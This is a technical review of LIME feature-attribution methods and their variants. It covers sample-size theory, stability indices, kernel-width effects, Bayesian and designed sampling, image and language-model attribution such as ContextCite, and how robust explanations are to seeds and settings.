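*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* contains the theorem behind Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for the values that LIME's coefficients approach on tables. The theorem covers any model with bounded outputs and any input within the range of the bins, as long as the regression has no penalty. For any chosen error and confidence level, a finite number of samples brings the whole list of coefficients within that error of fixed values, with at least that confidence.

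The theorem also gives a sufficient number of samples. This is about $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ for ten columns, four bins per column, outputs between −1 and 1, the default kernel width (whose square is 7.5), an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence. At a million queries a second, that would take nearly five million years. By contrast, the standard-error formula suggests that a few hundred samples would be enough if the residual spread were 0.2.

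Both figures can be right, because the theorem gives a number of samples that is sufficient for every bounded model, not the smallest number that works for a particular one. Its formula contains the seventh power of the number of columns and the eighth power of the number of bins. As in the standard-error formula, halving the error takes four times as many samples. Garreau and von Luxburg call the result "quite satisfactory" for studying LIME in normal use. That is fair if the aim is to know which values the coefficients approach, but the theorem doesn't help choose $N$. In practice, they advise making $N$ as large as possible.

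Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation*, worry that LIME's random draws cannot cover all $2^d$ patterns of presence and absence when the number of features $d$ is large. A linear surrogate doesn't need to cover them, since it estimates only one coefficient per feature and an intercept. The standard error depends on $N$ and the residuals, not on the number of patterns.

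The objection is stronger for a model that responds to a rare combination. If an image model outputs 1 only when ten particular superpixels are all present, one random sample in 1,024 includes all ten. With 1,000 samples, 38% of runs would contain no such sample apart from the original image. Vo and colleagues propose training a neural network to choose more useful samples, along with another that produces the explanations. This spreads the computation over many inputs, but the networks must be trained before the first explanation.

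### Two measures of stability

In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) propose two stability scores calculated from several LIME runs on the same input. Both range from 0 to 100, and higher is more stable.

The Variables Stability Index (VSI) measures whether the runs select the same features. For every pair of runs, it takes the share of selected features that appear in both, then averages over the pairs. Suppose two runs select income, debt and age, and a third selects income, debt and savings. The first two runs share all their features, and each shares two thirds of them with the third, so the VSI is 78.

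The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures whether a feature gets compatible coefficients in the runs that select it. Each run gives a 95% confidence interval for the coefficient, based on a formula for the variance of weighted ridge regression. The index is the share of interval pairs that overlap, averaged over the features.

Visani and colleagues tested the indices on a gradient boosting model that predicts whether a borrower will repay, using data from 56,311 loan applications to Italian lenders. With ten runs and seven features per explanation, computing both indices took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop. The indices were high for a group of settings that gave consistent explanations for a borrower, and lower for a poor choice of kernel width and ridge penalty that gave a different explanation on each run.

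A high CSI does not show that the coefficients are precise. Two 95% intervals of equal width fail to overlap only if the estimates differ by more than 3.9 standard errors, which happens in about 0.6% of pairs if the intervals are accurate. Because noisier coefficients have wider intervals, the index should be above 99 however small $N$ is. In the example with effects of 0.03 and 0.02, it would be near its maximum at 1,000 samples, even though the two effects are in the wrong order in 29% of runs. A low CSI is more informative, since it means that the coefficients vary more than their intervals allow for. The width of the intervals is a better measure of precision than the CSI.

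### Choosing N while LIME runs

Instead of fixing $N$ in advance, S-LIME keeps drawing samples until the selection of features looks repeatable:

1. Draw an initial set of samples, such as 1,000, and begin lasso.
2. Each time a feature is about to enter, find the two candidates most correlated with the part of the output not yet explained.
3. Test whether a new set of samples would probably put them in the same order. If so, let the leading one in and continue.
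4. If not, estimate how many samples the test would need, draw the extra ones and start again.
5. Stop once enough features have entered, or after a last pass without tests if $N$ has reached a cap.

Let $\hat{c}_1$ and $\hat{c}_2$ be the averages, over the samples, of each candidate's value times the unexplained output. The test requires

$$\hat{c}_1 - \hat{c}_2 > z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2v}{N}}$$

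where $v$ is the variance of the difference for a single sample and $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5% significance level. The factor of 2 appears because the present run and the imagined repeat are both random. If the observed gap corresponds to a value of $z$ below $z_\alpha$, the new sample size is $N \times (z_\alpha / z)^2$.

For the two coefficients of 0.03 and 0.02, the same rule gives $z = 0.40$ at 1,000 samples, assuming the observed gap equals the true one. The rule would therefore increase $N$ to about 17,300, and only 1% of runs would then rank the two coefficients wrongly.

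The table gives results on 50 tumour records and 50 sepsis patients, with 20 runs for each. The Jaccard index is the number of features two runs share divided by the number that appear in either.

| Features compared | Tumours, LIME | Tumours, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Top 2 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Top 3 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
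| Top 4 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Top 5 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

S-LIME was more stable throughout, but it could use up to 10,000 samples on the tumour data and 100,000 on the sepsis data, while ordinary LIME had 1,000. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the tests and how much from the extra samples. S-LIME's real advantage is that it can stop early on easy inputs.

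The cap is necessary because two features may have exactly equal effects, in which case no number of samples can determine which should rank higher. An explanation that lists one above the other is then misleading, even if every run produces the same order.

An interval around each coefficient shows such ties. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) develops Bayesian versions of LIME and of KernelSHAP, a related method, that return a credible interval with each score. This is a range that contains the feature's importance with a stated probability, such as 95%. The paper also uses the uncertainty to estimate how many samples will give the precision the user wants, so the user doesn't have to guess $N$. In the running example, a 95% interval around 0.02 would extend from about −0.005 to 0.045 with 1,000 samples, and narrowing it to ±0.005 would take about 24,600 samples.

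### Adding prior knowledge

Thousands of queries may take too long on a slow model. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) found that LIME could use only about 100 samples within a 20-second limit when explaining InceptionV3's output for a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog. Three runs highlighted noticeably different parts of the picture. Their method, BayLIME, compensates for the small sample with prior knowledge, such as explanations of similar inputs or the output of another attribution method.

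For a single standardised feature with equally weighted samples, BayLIME's coefficient is a weighted average:

$$\beta = \frac{k\,\mu_0 + N\hat{\beta}}{k + N}$$

Here $\hat{\beta}$ is the estimate from the new samples, $\mu_0$ is the prior estimate, and $k$ is the number of samples the prior counts as. If $k$ is 200, the prior has half the weight at 200 samples and about 4% at 5,000. Because the prior is the same in every run, it reduces the variation between runs.

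Zhao and colleagues explained house-price predictions 200 times at each of many sample sizes and measured how closely the feature rankings agreed. Agreement was very low for ordinary LIME below about 200 samples. BayLIME did no better without an informative prior, but considerably better with one. On 1,000 photographs, BayLIME with a prior taken from a map by Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, scored better on deletion and insertion tests than Grad-CAM, LIME or SHAP, especially with 100 to 400 samples.

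The improvement in fidelity matters more than the improvement in agreement, because any fixed prior makes runs agree, even a wrong one. In one of the house-price experiments, adding samples at first made BayLIME's explanations less consistent, since the new evidence pulled them away from the prior they shared. Zhao and colleagues accept that a bad prior could make the explanations "consistently and robustly bad", but they argue that a prior is evidence, which users shouldn't discard without a reason. Users therefore have to find a prior they can trust.

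### Removing or planning the random draws

DLIME fits the surrogate to a cluster of real records near the input instead of to randomly drawn samples, so running it twice on the same data gives the same explanation.

However, Visani and colleagues warn that the surrogate may fit badly where there are few training records, and Zhou and colleagues add that dataset size affects cluster quality. A few hundred neighbours are also a small sample, so DLIME could have given a different explanation if the bank had collected data on different applicants. Repeated runs on the same data can't reveal this. Fixing the random seed in ordinary LIME has the same drawback, since it makes every run identical but no more accurate.

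*Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) keeps the number of queries small by planning where to sample. Many of LIME's random samples fall so far from the input that the kernel gives them almost no weight, yet each takes as much computation as a useful one. Green LIME uses the statistical theory of experimental design to search for a set of points that minimises the determinant of the coefficients' error matrix, a single number that summarises the coefficients' joint uncertainty. With one feature, the best design has two points at equal distances on either side of the input. Green LIME then scatters the remaining samples closely around the design points and adds the input itself.

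Stadler and colleagues tested Green LIME on a smooth curve with one feature. They explained 11 points 100 times each, using ten samples per explanation. Green LIME had a lower average error than LIME at ten of the points, by between less than 0.1% and 21%. At the remaining point, at the end of the range, its error was 35% higher.

These gains depend on a well-chosen kernel width. Stadler and colleagues chose their widths with a procedure that runs LIME repeatedly, which they acknowledge would be unsuitable for a model that takes a lot of compute to run. The search for a width could use as much compute as the ten well-placed samples save. The test also doesn't show how well the design works with many features or when LIME has to select among them.

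### Repeatable explanations can be wrong

All these methods aim to bring the coefficients close to a stable value, but that value may be misleading. In the earlier decision-tree example, where the tree's threshold fell inside a bin, LIME's coefficient of −0.13 was the limit with unlimited samples. With the package's default of 5,000 samples, the standard error would be about 0.015, so LIME would report a negative effect in practically every run. The explanation would pass any stability test but have the wrong sign for the only column the model uses.

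Fewer samples would make a user more suspicious. With 100 samples, the standard error would be about 0.1, and the sign would change in roughly one run in ten. Increasing $N$ would remove this variation without changing the cause.

Visani and colleagues make the same point about their indices, which measure whether runs agree but not whether the surrogate is close to the model. *OptiLIME* (2020), a follow-up, therefore measures stability and fit separately, using $R^2$ for the fit. In the tree example, $R^2$ would be about 0.02, so the user could at least see that the surrogate explains almost nothing.

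### Large language models

Language models make sampling harder because each query is expensive and a prompt can contain hundreds of sentences. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapted LIME's approach to this setting. Given documents, a question and the model's answer, ContextCite estimates which sentences in the documents led the model to make a particular statement:

1. Remove each sentence from the documents with probability one half.
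2. Compute the probability that the model would still produce the original statement. This takes one pass through the model, with no new text to generate.
3. Convert this probability to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear model better.
4. Repeat with other random removals, then fit a linear surrogate with lasso. Its coefficients are the sentences' scores.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica using a text of 98 sentences, and ContextCite needed only 32 altered copies of it. Ordinary least squares could not work with so few, because infinitely many combinations of 98 coefficients would fit 32 outputs perfectly. Lasso tends to set most coefficients to zero. This suited the example because two sentences appeared to account for most of the answer and their effects roughly added up. In general, the number of samples lasso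 needs grows roughly with the number of features that matter times the logarithm of the total number of features.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that such sparsity is common. They removed sentences one at a time from news articles and Wikipedia pages and counted how many removals changed the statement's probability by a factor of two or more. The count was usually small, even for long texts. With few altered copies, lasso also predicted the effects of new removals more accurately than least squares.

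In tests on two language models and three datasets, with up to 1,000 examples from each dataset, ContextCite matched or outperformed scores based on attention, gradients, textual similarity and removing one sentence at a time, even with only 32 altered copies. Using up to 256 could improve the results further. Removing one sentence at a time takes one pass per sentence, and the Wikipedia articles in one dataset averaged 166 sentences, with a maximum of 872.

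Lasso made explanations unstable in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, yet it lets ContextCite work with a tiny sample. These results are compatible because a few dominant sentences are easy to find, whereas features with nearly equal effects are hard to rank. ContextCite identified a malicious instruction hidden in a document as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time, and such an instruction usually has a much larger effect than the sentences around it. The comparison with other methods measured how strongly the top sentences affected the answer and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals, but not whether a second run would choose the same sentences. The lower places in a ranking based on 32 copies therefore deserve the same caution as LIME's fourth and fifth features.

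*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same lasso procedure to individual tokens, again with fewer altered copies than features. Each new answer still needs its own set of altered copies, because a surrogate describes only one answer. *AttriBoT* (2024) tries to reduce the computation needed to remove single sentences, for instance by using a smaller language model in place of the one being explained. The smaller the replacement model, the less its attributions resembled those of the original, and extra queries to the replacement would not correct this.

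## How wide LIME's neighbourhood should be

Drawing more samples brings LIME's coefficients closer to fixed values, but the kernel width affects what those values are. The width sets how quickly a sample's weight falls with distance from the input. The LIME package's README, in the copy on uithub, describes an explanation as a linear approximation of the model in the vicinity of the input. The kernel width determines how far that vicinity extends, so calling an explanation "local" means little without a chosen width.

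### How local the default is

For a table divided into bins, the squared distance between a sample and the input is $k$, the number of columns in which the sample falls outside the input's bin. The sample's weight is

$$\pi = \exp\!\left(-\frac{k}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where $\nu$ is the kernel width. Descriptions of the default width disagree. The package's code, which Snyk's *How to use lime* reproduces, sets it to $0.75\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ columns. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives $\sqrt{0.75d}$, while Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, give $0.75d$. A wrapper around the package, DIANNA's *Source code for lime_tabular*, replaces the default with 25. With ten columns, these widths have the following effects:

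| Width | Value for ten columns | Weight of a sample outside all ten bins |
|---|---|---|
| Package code, 0.75√d | 2.37 | 0.41 |
| *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, √(0.75d) | 2.74 | 0.51 |
| *Explaining the Explainer*, 0.75d | 7.5 | 0.91 |
| DIANNA, 25 | 25 | 0.99 |

The first row applies to users of the package. The number of columns cancels out of the first two weights, so they stay at 0.41 and 0.51 however many columns the data has. A sample that shares no bin with the input therefore counts 41% as much as a copy of the input would.

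Such weights do little to make the fit local. With four bins per column, a random sample falls outside the input's bin in 7.5 of ten columns on average. The package's default weighting lowers this average only to 7.3. Only about two in 5,000 samples share at least eight of the ten bins with the input. The default explanation of a table row therefore mostly describes the model's behaviour across the whole range of the training data. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu likewise conclude in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) that the default width "cannot be regarded as truly local".

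### The two extremes and the change of sign

As the kernel gets very wide, all weights approach 1, so the weighted averages behind a column's coefficient become plain averages. With $p$ bins per column, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* writes this limit for column $j$ as

$$\beta_j = \frac{p}{p-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[f \mid \text{column } j \text{ in the input's bin}\big] - \mathbb{E}[f]\Big)$$

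This compares the model's average output inside the input's bin with the model's overall average. Widening the kernel further changes nothing.

The same paper states that all coefficients go to zero at the other extreme, when the kernel is very narrow. Garreau and von Luxburg explain that only samples matching the input in every bin keep any weight, so the regression has no variation to learn from and fits a constant. With ten columns, 5,000 samples have only about a 13% chance of including even one that differs from the input in exactly one bin.

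However, a narrow kernel makes the coefficients vanish only when there is also a ridge penalty or a shortage of samples. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* itself shows that, without a penalty, the width has no effect on the coefficients of a linear model, so narrowing the kernel can't shrink them to zero. With unlimited samples and no penalty, a very narrow kernel makes each coefficient reflect the effect of moving one column out of its bin while the others stay in theirs. In the two-word film review, for instance, the coefficients would approach 0.6 and 0.4.

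Between the extremes, a coefficient can change sign. Suppose a model predicts a patient's chance of recovery from two columns, drug dose and blood pressure. For people whose blood pressure is in this patient's bin, the patient's dose raises the prediction by 0.3 compared with other doses. For everyone else, it lowers the prediction by 0.2. The coefficient for dose is an average of these two effects, and the kernel width decides how much each one counts:

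| Kernel width | Coefficient without a penalty | Coefficient with the package's ridge penalty and 5,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1.06 (package default) | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 25 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

A doctor who kept the default width would read that the dose slightly harms this patient's chances, but the model predicts that it helps people with this patient's blood pressure. The negative coefficient correctly describes the model's behaviour across patients in general.

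*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* reports an experiment on the Wine dataset that used LIME to explain a kernel regressor, a smooth nonlinear model, 100 times with 1,000 samples while varying the kernel width. The plotted coefficients are zero at zero width and level off when the kernel is wide, but the third feature's coefficient changes sign in between. The documentation of ELI5, another explanation library, similarly warns that neighbourhoods of different sizes can produce opposite explanations.

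Without a penalty, the sign can change only if the columns interact. When the output is a sum of separate functions of each column, the other columns cancel out of the comparison and the width has no effect. This depends on measuring distance by counting bins, as the package does. Garreau and von Luxburg studied a simplified version of LIME that measures distance between the actual values, and found that some widths made an important feature disappear from the explanation of a linear model.

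*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* calls the sign changes worrying and recommends a wide kernel, which avoids the region where coefficients vary most. It considers the package's default satisfactory for this reason. The advice is sensible for someone who wants a stable explanation, but an explanation that describes patients in general may be no use to a doctor treating a particular patient.

### Trading stability against fit

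*OptiLIME* treats the choice of kernel width as a compromise between fit and stability. A narrow kernel should let a linear surrogate fit better, because a curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. But it should also make the coefficients vary more between runs, because a slope estimated from points close together is less certain.

The paper tests this on a one-feature model, a degree-5 polynomial fitted to 20 points from the curve $x \sin x + 10$. As the kernel widened, the surrogate's $R^2$ fell and the Coefficients Stability Index, a measure of agreement between runs, rose. Both measures were noisy, but smooth monotonic curves fitted them well, with average errors of 0.005 for $R^2$ and 0.026 for the index.

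OptiLIME then looks for the widest kernel that still fits well enough:

1. The user sets a target $R^2$, such as 0.9.
2. LIME runs at a number of random widths, 20 in the example, and records $R^2$ for each.
3. Bayesian optimisation, a search that uses earlier results to decide where to look next, tries 40 more widths. It aims for the width at which $R^2$ equals the target.

Since $R^2$ tends to fall as the kernel widens, this is the widest kernel that meets the target, and so the most stable one. In the example, the search settled near 0.3.

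*OptiLIME* also applies the search to a model that predicts the risk of death over 20 years from 79 clinical measurements. The data covered 14,407 people. The paper explains the predictions for two of them, chosen at random, with a target of 0.9. One more year of age added 3.56 points to the predicted risk for a 65-year-old but 0.79 for a 49-year-old. The best width also differed between the two, which is a reason not to use one width for a whole dataset.

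An $R^2$ target of 0.9 is still a choice, but users can reason about it more easily than about a width of 0.3. In some cases no width reaches the target. For the decision tree whose threshold fell inside a bin, $R^2$ stays below 0.03 at every width. A user would learn this only after running LIME dozens of times.

The paper also argues against the ridge penalty. Such penalties help with noisy data, but LIME's data have no noise because each output is exactly what the model returns for that sample. At small widths the sample weights are tiny, so the penalty dominates the fit and flattens the surrogate, as it did for the patient's dose at a width of 0.25.

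Zhao and colleagues try to make explanations less sensitive to the choice of width with BayLIME, which adds prior knowledge to the surrogate. They measure how far the coefficients move for a given change in width and take the median over many pairs of plausible widths. The prior doesn't depend on the kernel, so giving it more influence makes the explanation more stable. For the patient, though, a prior that hid the change of sign would also hide that the drug's effect depends on blood pressure.

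### Narrow kernels on images

OptiLIME's experiment had plenty of samples close to the input, but with photographs, LIME removes about half of the superpixels in a typical sample. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) argue in *GLIME* that this makes LIME unstable at the package's default image width of 0.25. In their formula, a sample with $k$ superpixels missing has a weight of $\exp(-k/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the width. If the image has 20 superpixels, a sample missing ten has a weight of about $10^{-70}$, and even a sample missing one has a weight of only $10^{-7}$. The ridge penalty then outweighs the data and pushes the coefficients towards zero.

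They tested this with the ResNet18 network on 100 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class. At a width of 0.25, pairs of LIME runs had a Jaccard index of only about 0.4 for their top 20 superpixels, even with more than 2,000 samples. The surrogate's $R^2$ was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5. OptiLIME found the opposite, with narrow widths giving the best fit, but a narrow kernel can improve the fit only if enough samples fall inside it.

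The diagnosis is correct for the settings that Tan and colleagues used, but they replaced the package's default cosine distance with Euclidean distance. With cosine distance, a sample that lacks half of its superpixels is at a distance of 0.29. At a width of 0.25, the kernel formula from the package's table code gives it a weight of about 0.5. The near-zero weights therefore come from using Euclidean distance with a width suited to cosine distance. In the documentation for its Xplique library, where the default width for images is 45, DEEL similarly warns that a width badly matched to the input size can bring all the similarities close to zero.

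GLIME, the method that Tan and colleagues propose, builds the weights into the sampling. Instead of removing half of the superpixels and then giving most samples almost no weight, its binomial version keeps each superpixel with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

and weights all samples equally. With unlimited samples this gives the same explanation as LIME. A Gaussian version adds random noise to the input instead, so it needs no replacement colour. The table shows the top-20 Jaccard index for both versions with 1,024 samples. For the Gaussian version, the width is the standard deviation of the noise.

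| Width | Chance that a superpixel stays | Binomial GLIME | Gaussian GLIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9999999 | 0.998 | 0.911 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.772 | 0.912 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.725 | 0.915 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.661 | 0.910 |

The most impressive result, at a width of 0.25, is the least convincing. If the experiment followed the formula exactly, fewer than 1% of runs at that width would contain any altered copy of a photograph with 60 superpixels. The other runs would have nothing to compare, and their empty explanations could easily agree. The binomial results at widths of 0.5 and above are better evidence that moving the weights into the sampling helps.

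Tan and colleagues also prove upper bounds on how many samples each method needs. The bound grows exponentially with the number of superpixels for LIME, but only polynomially for binomial GLIME. They conclude that GLIME converges exponentially faster. But an upper bound doesn't prove that LIME needs that many samples.

In a user study, ten people rated from 1 to 5 how well each explanation matched their own understanding of a correct prediction. GLIME averaged 3.37 and LIME 2.96. For incorrect predictions, participants rated how much the explanation helped them see why the network was wrong. The gap was larger here, with GLIME averaging 3.42 and LIME 2.33. These ratings show which explanations people found helpful, but a helpful explanation may not reflect how the network reached its prediction.

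### When LIME becomes a smoothed gradient

If LIME skips the bins and samples numbers close to the input, its coefficients approach an average of gradients. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) prove this for a simplified version called C-LIME. C-LIME draws samples $a$ from a normal distribution centred on the input, with standard deviation $\sigma$ for every feature, and fits a linear regression with equal weights and no penalty.

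With many samples, the regression coefficient of feature $i$ is the covariance between the feature and the output, divided by the feature's variance. By Stein's lemma, a standard result about normal distributions, this covariance equals $\sigma^2$ times the average partial derivative. The variance is also $\sigma^2$, so it cancels:

$$\beta_i = \frac{\mathrm{cov}\big(a_i, f(a)\big)}{\sigma^2} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f(a)}{\partial a_i}\right]$$

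SmoothGrad computes the average on the right from gradients at noisy copies of the input. As $\sigma$ shrinks, this average approaches the plain gradient.

A very small neighbourhood brings back the saturation problem. The saturated function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ has a slope of 1 below $x = 1$ and 0 above it, so the coefficient at $x = 2$ is the share of samples that fall below 1. This is practically 0 for $\sigma = 0.25$, 0.16 for $\sigma = 1$ and 0.40 for $\sigma = 4$. Someone who wants to know why the output is 1 instead of 0 needs a neighbourhood wide enough to include points below $x = 1$.

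When gradients are available, SmoothGrad is usually the better way to compute this average. It converged faster than C-LIME in experiments by Agarwal and colleagues. Their bound on the number of samples needed grows logarithmically with the number of features for SmoothGrad, but slightly faster than linearly for C-LIME.

Even with the bins switched off, the package samples differently from C-LIME. By default, it draws standardised values around the training average and uses the kernel to give more weight to those near the input. Multiplying this sampling distribution by the kernel gives another normal distribution. Its centre, by a formula from Garreau and von Luxburg, is $x/(1 + \nu^2)$, where $x$ is the standardised input and $\nu$ is the kernel width. With ten columns and the default width, that is $0.15x$. By the same reasoning as for C-LIME, the coefficients then approach the smoothed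 gradient at a point only 15% of the way from the average person to the applicant being explained. A width of one third would move the point 90% of the way there, but in ten dimensions hardly any samples would keep a useful weight. It is better to sample around the input, which the package offers as an option.

When LIME bins a column, its coefficients no longer correspond to gradients, except in simple cases such as linear models. For example, suppose a model has one column, with values spread evenly from 0 to 100, and its output is $|x - 50|/50$. At $x = 55$ the output rises by 0.02 for each unit, so the gradient is positive. The average output is 0.25 in the input's bin, from 50 to 75, and 0.58 across the other three, so LIME's coefficient is −0.33. Changing the kernel width can't fix this, because there are no other columns for this one to interact with. The coefficient correctly shows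 that outputs in this bin are lower on average than elsewhere, but a user who took it for a slope would expect the output to fall as $x$ rises.

### Surrogates that can bend

A wide neighbourhood would do less harm if the surrogate could fit a curve. Shrestha and colleagues replace the linear surrogate with multivariate adaptive regression splines, which join straight pieces at points chosen to fit the data. Their method, HF-LIME, also samples directly from a ball around the input, with more points at distances the kernel weights more heavily. This sampling comes from LEMON, a 2023 method that keeps the linear surrogate.

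They compared the three methods on five datasets and three kinds of model, using the root-mean-square difference between the surrogate's output and the model's predicted probability. These are the errors for a neural network trained on the Wine data:

| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 1.0 | 0.262 | 0.205 | 0.106 |
| 2.7 (package default) | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
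| 4.0 | 0.811 | 0.339 | 0.203 |

Across all the tests, LEMON reduced LIME's error by 47% on average and HF-LIME reduced it by 65%, so most of the improvement came from sampling near the input. Splines helped more in narrow neighbourhoods than in wide ones, though the opposite might be expected. Averaged over all the datasets and models, HF-LIME's error was about 47% lower than LEMON's at a width of 0.1 and about 22% lower at 4.0.

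The comparison puts LIME at a disadvantage because the test points came from the same kind of ball that the other two methods trained on. LIME's error reached 0.811 here and 0.985 on breast cancer data, whereas always guessing a probability of 0.5 would keep the error at or below 0.5. LIME's linear surrogate was probably extrapolating beyond the region where it fitted well.

A better fit also doesn't guarantee better feature scores. HF-LIME scores a feature by combining the coefficients of all its spline pieces. A spline can match the function $|x - 1|$ exactly with two pieces, one on each side of the bend, that each have a coefficient of 1. Adding these coefficients would give a score of 2 for every input, which doesn't show that the slope is −1 to the left of the bend and 1 to the right.

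Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, use a different flexible surrogate. They fit a decision tree to the perturbed samples, convert it into a small neural network, and train that network further. The conversion replaces the tree's hard thresholds with gradual ones, so the surrogate's output changes smoothly. When the model being explained was a four-layer neural network, this surrogate had a higher $R^2$ than a linear one on seven of eight datasets. On California Housing it scored 0.96, compared with 0.30 for the linear surrogate. The exception was Ames Housing, where the neural tree scored 0.71 and the linear surrogate 0.87.

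Stability was lower than with the linear surrogate on all eight datasets. The difference was usually very small, but on handwritten digits stability fell from 0.98 to 0.82. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that this variation can increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. That could help someone who runs the method many times and can recognise the best result, but most users run it once.

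Both methods still need a kernel width. Shrestha and colleagues report results for six widths but give no rule for choosing among them, and the neural tree weights its training samples by distance, as LIME does. ABLE, a 2025 method, instead fits its surrogate at the nearest decision boundary, so the model determines the neighbourhood. This is more useful for learning what would reverse a decision than for learning how the model behaves around the input.

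## How much explanations change with settings and inputs

An explanation can change when the seed or a setting changes, when the input changes slightly, or when the model changes. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) divides robustness tests along the same lines. Experiments have found large changes of all three kinds. Some of these changes are faults, but others accurately reflect how the model behaves. The measures researchers use to compare explanations can also make a change look larger or smaller than it is.

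### When a changed explanation is a fault

Any difference a new seed makes to a LIME explanation is sampling error, because the model and the quantity being estimated stay the same. Changing the number of perturbations $N$ or integration steps $m$ likewise affects only the accuracy of the estimate. Changing the baseline, superpixels or kernel width changes the quantity being estimated, so a different explanation can be correct. The difference is still a problem if the user had no reason to prefer one value.

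When an explanation changes because the input changed, it is harder to judge, since even a large change can be correct. For the saturated function, moving $x$ from 0.99 to 1.01 correctly changes the gradient from 1 to 0, although the output only rises from 0.99 to 1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives attributions of 0.99 and 1, the same as the outputs.

With more features, Integrated Gradients can jump too. Take $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0), and let LIME use all four on-off combinations with equal weights, setting removed features to 0:

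| Input | Output | Integrated Gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.99) | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.505 and 0.495 |
| (0.99, 1) | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.495 and 0.505 |

Integrated Gradients gives all the attribution to $x_1$ for the first input and to $x_2$ for the second, because that feature is always the larger one along the straight path to the input. LIME's scores barely change because either feature alone produces nearly the full output in both cases. Neither method has made an error, but a user who concluded from the first row that $x_2$ doesn't matter would be relying on a difference of 0.01 between the inputs.

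When a model changes, its explanations should often change too. If a bank retrains its model and the new version stops using income, an explanation that still includes income as a factor is wrong, even if it is stable.

### Seeds and settings on 1,735 photographs

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, tested the settings of seven attribution methods on 1,735 ImageNet photographs that four classifiers all labelled correctly. Two of the classifiers were ordinary versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The other two had the same architectures but were trained adversarially, which teaches a network to keep its answer when small disturbances alter the picture. This robustness lowered accuracy on ImageNet's validation set, where the robust networks classified 51% and 56% of images correctly, against 69% and 76% for the ordinary ones.

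Bansal and colleagues compared attribution maps with three measures, on each of which identical maps score 1:

- Spearman rank correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels.
- The correlation between histograms of oriented gradients compares the edges in the two maps.
- Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares local patterns of brightness and contrast.

For LIME, Bansal and colleagues cut each photograph into 50 superpixels and compared the map from seed 0 with the maps from seeds 1 to 4. The average SSIM was 0.59 for GoogLeNet and 0.56 for ResNet-50. It rose to 0.71 and 0.67 for the adversarially trained, or robust, versions, but the other two measures did not consistently favour the robust networks. They suggest that adversarial training protects against changes to individual pixels but not against the loss of whole patches.

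They also compared maps made with $N = 500$ and $N = 1{,}000$, which again differed noticeably. In one example, chosen to show a large contrast between the ordinary and the robust ResNet-50, the SSIM was 0.09 for the ordinary network and 0.57 for the robust one. These differences are also sampling error, so more samples would reduce them.

*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) also finds that repeated runs of LIME often can't be relied on to rank features consistently. The study took 50 inputs from each of four tabular datasets and ran LIME 50 times on each input. It treats a feature's scores across the runs as a distribution and measures how well two features' distributions separate, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. The ranking is reliable down to position $k$ if the top $k$ features are all separated by at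 least a chosen amount.

For a random forest, with the same number of samples for both methods, LIME's reliable ranking was at least as long as that of the related method SHAP for 0%, 0%, 36% and 16% of the inputs in the four datasets. However, on the first two datasets, that number was large enough for SHAP to return practically identical scores in every run, leaving no sampling error to measure.

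If the scores are normally distributed, a simple formula gives the separation. For the earlier pair of features, with effects of 0.03 and 0.02, the separation is 0.47 at 1,000 samples, 0.77 at 5,000 and 0.96 at 20,000. The share of a ranking that counts as reliable therefore depends on the number of samples $N$ and the chosen threshold as well as the method.

### Why averages hide changes in single explanations

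Two different maps might be equally good, so Bansal and colleagues also measured how much the quality of explanations varied. They used insertion and deletion tests and a localisation error, which measures how badly a map locates the main object. When only LIME's seed changed, the insertion score for a single photograph had a standard deviation of about 0.04, and average scores for the four networks ranged from 0.38 to 0.72. The localisation error varied much more across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.16 around an average of 0.30 for the ordinary ResNet-50.

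To find out which settings mattered most, they then averaged the scores of all the photographs for each value of a setting and measured how much these averages varied. Changing the number of superpixels moved the average insertion score 130.5 times as much as changing the seed.

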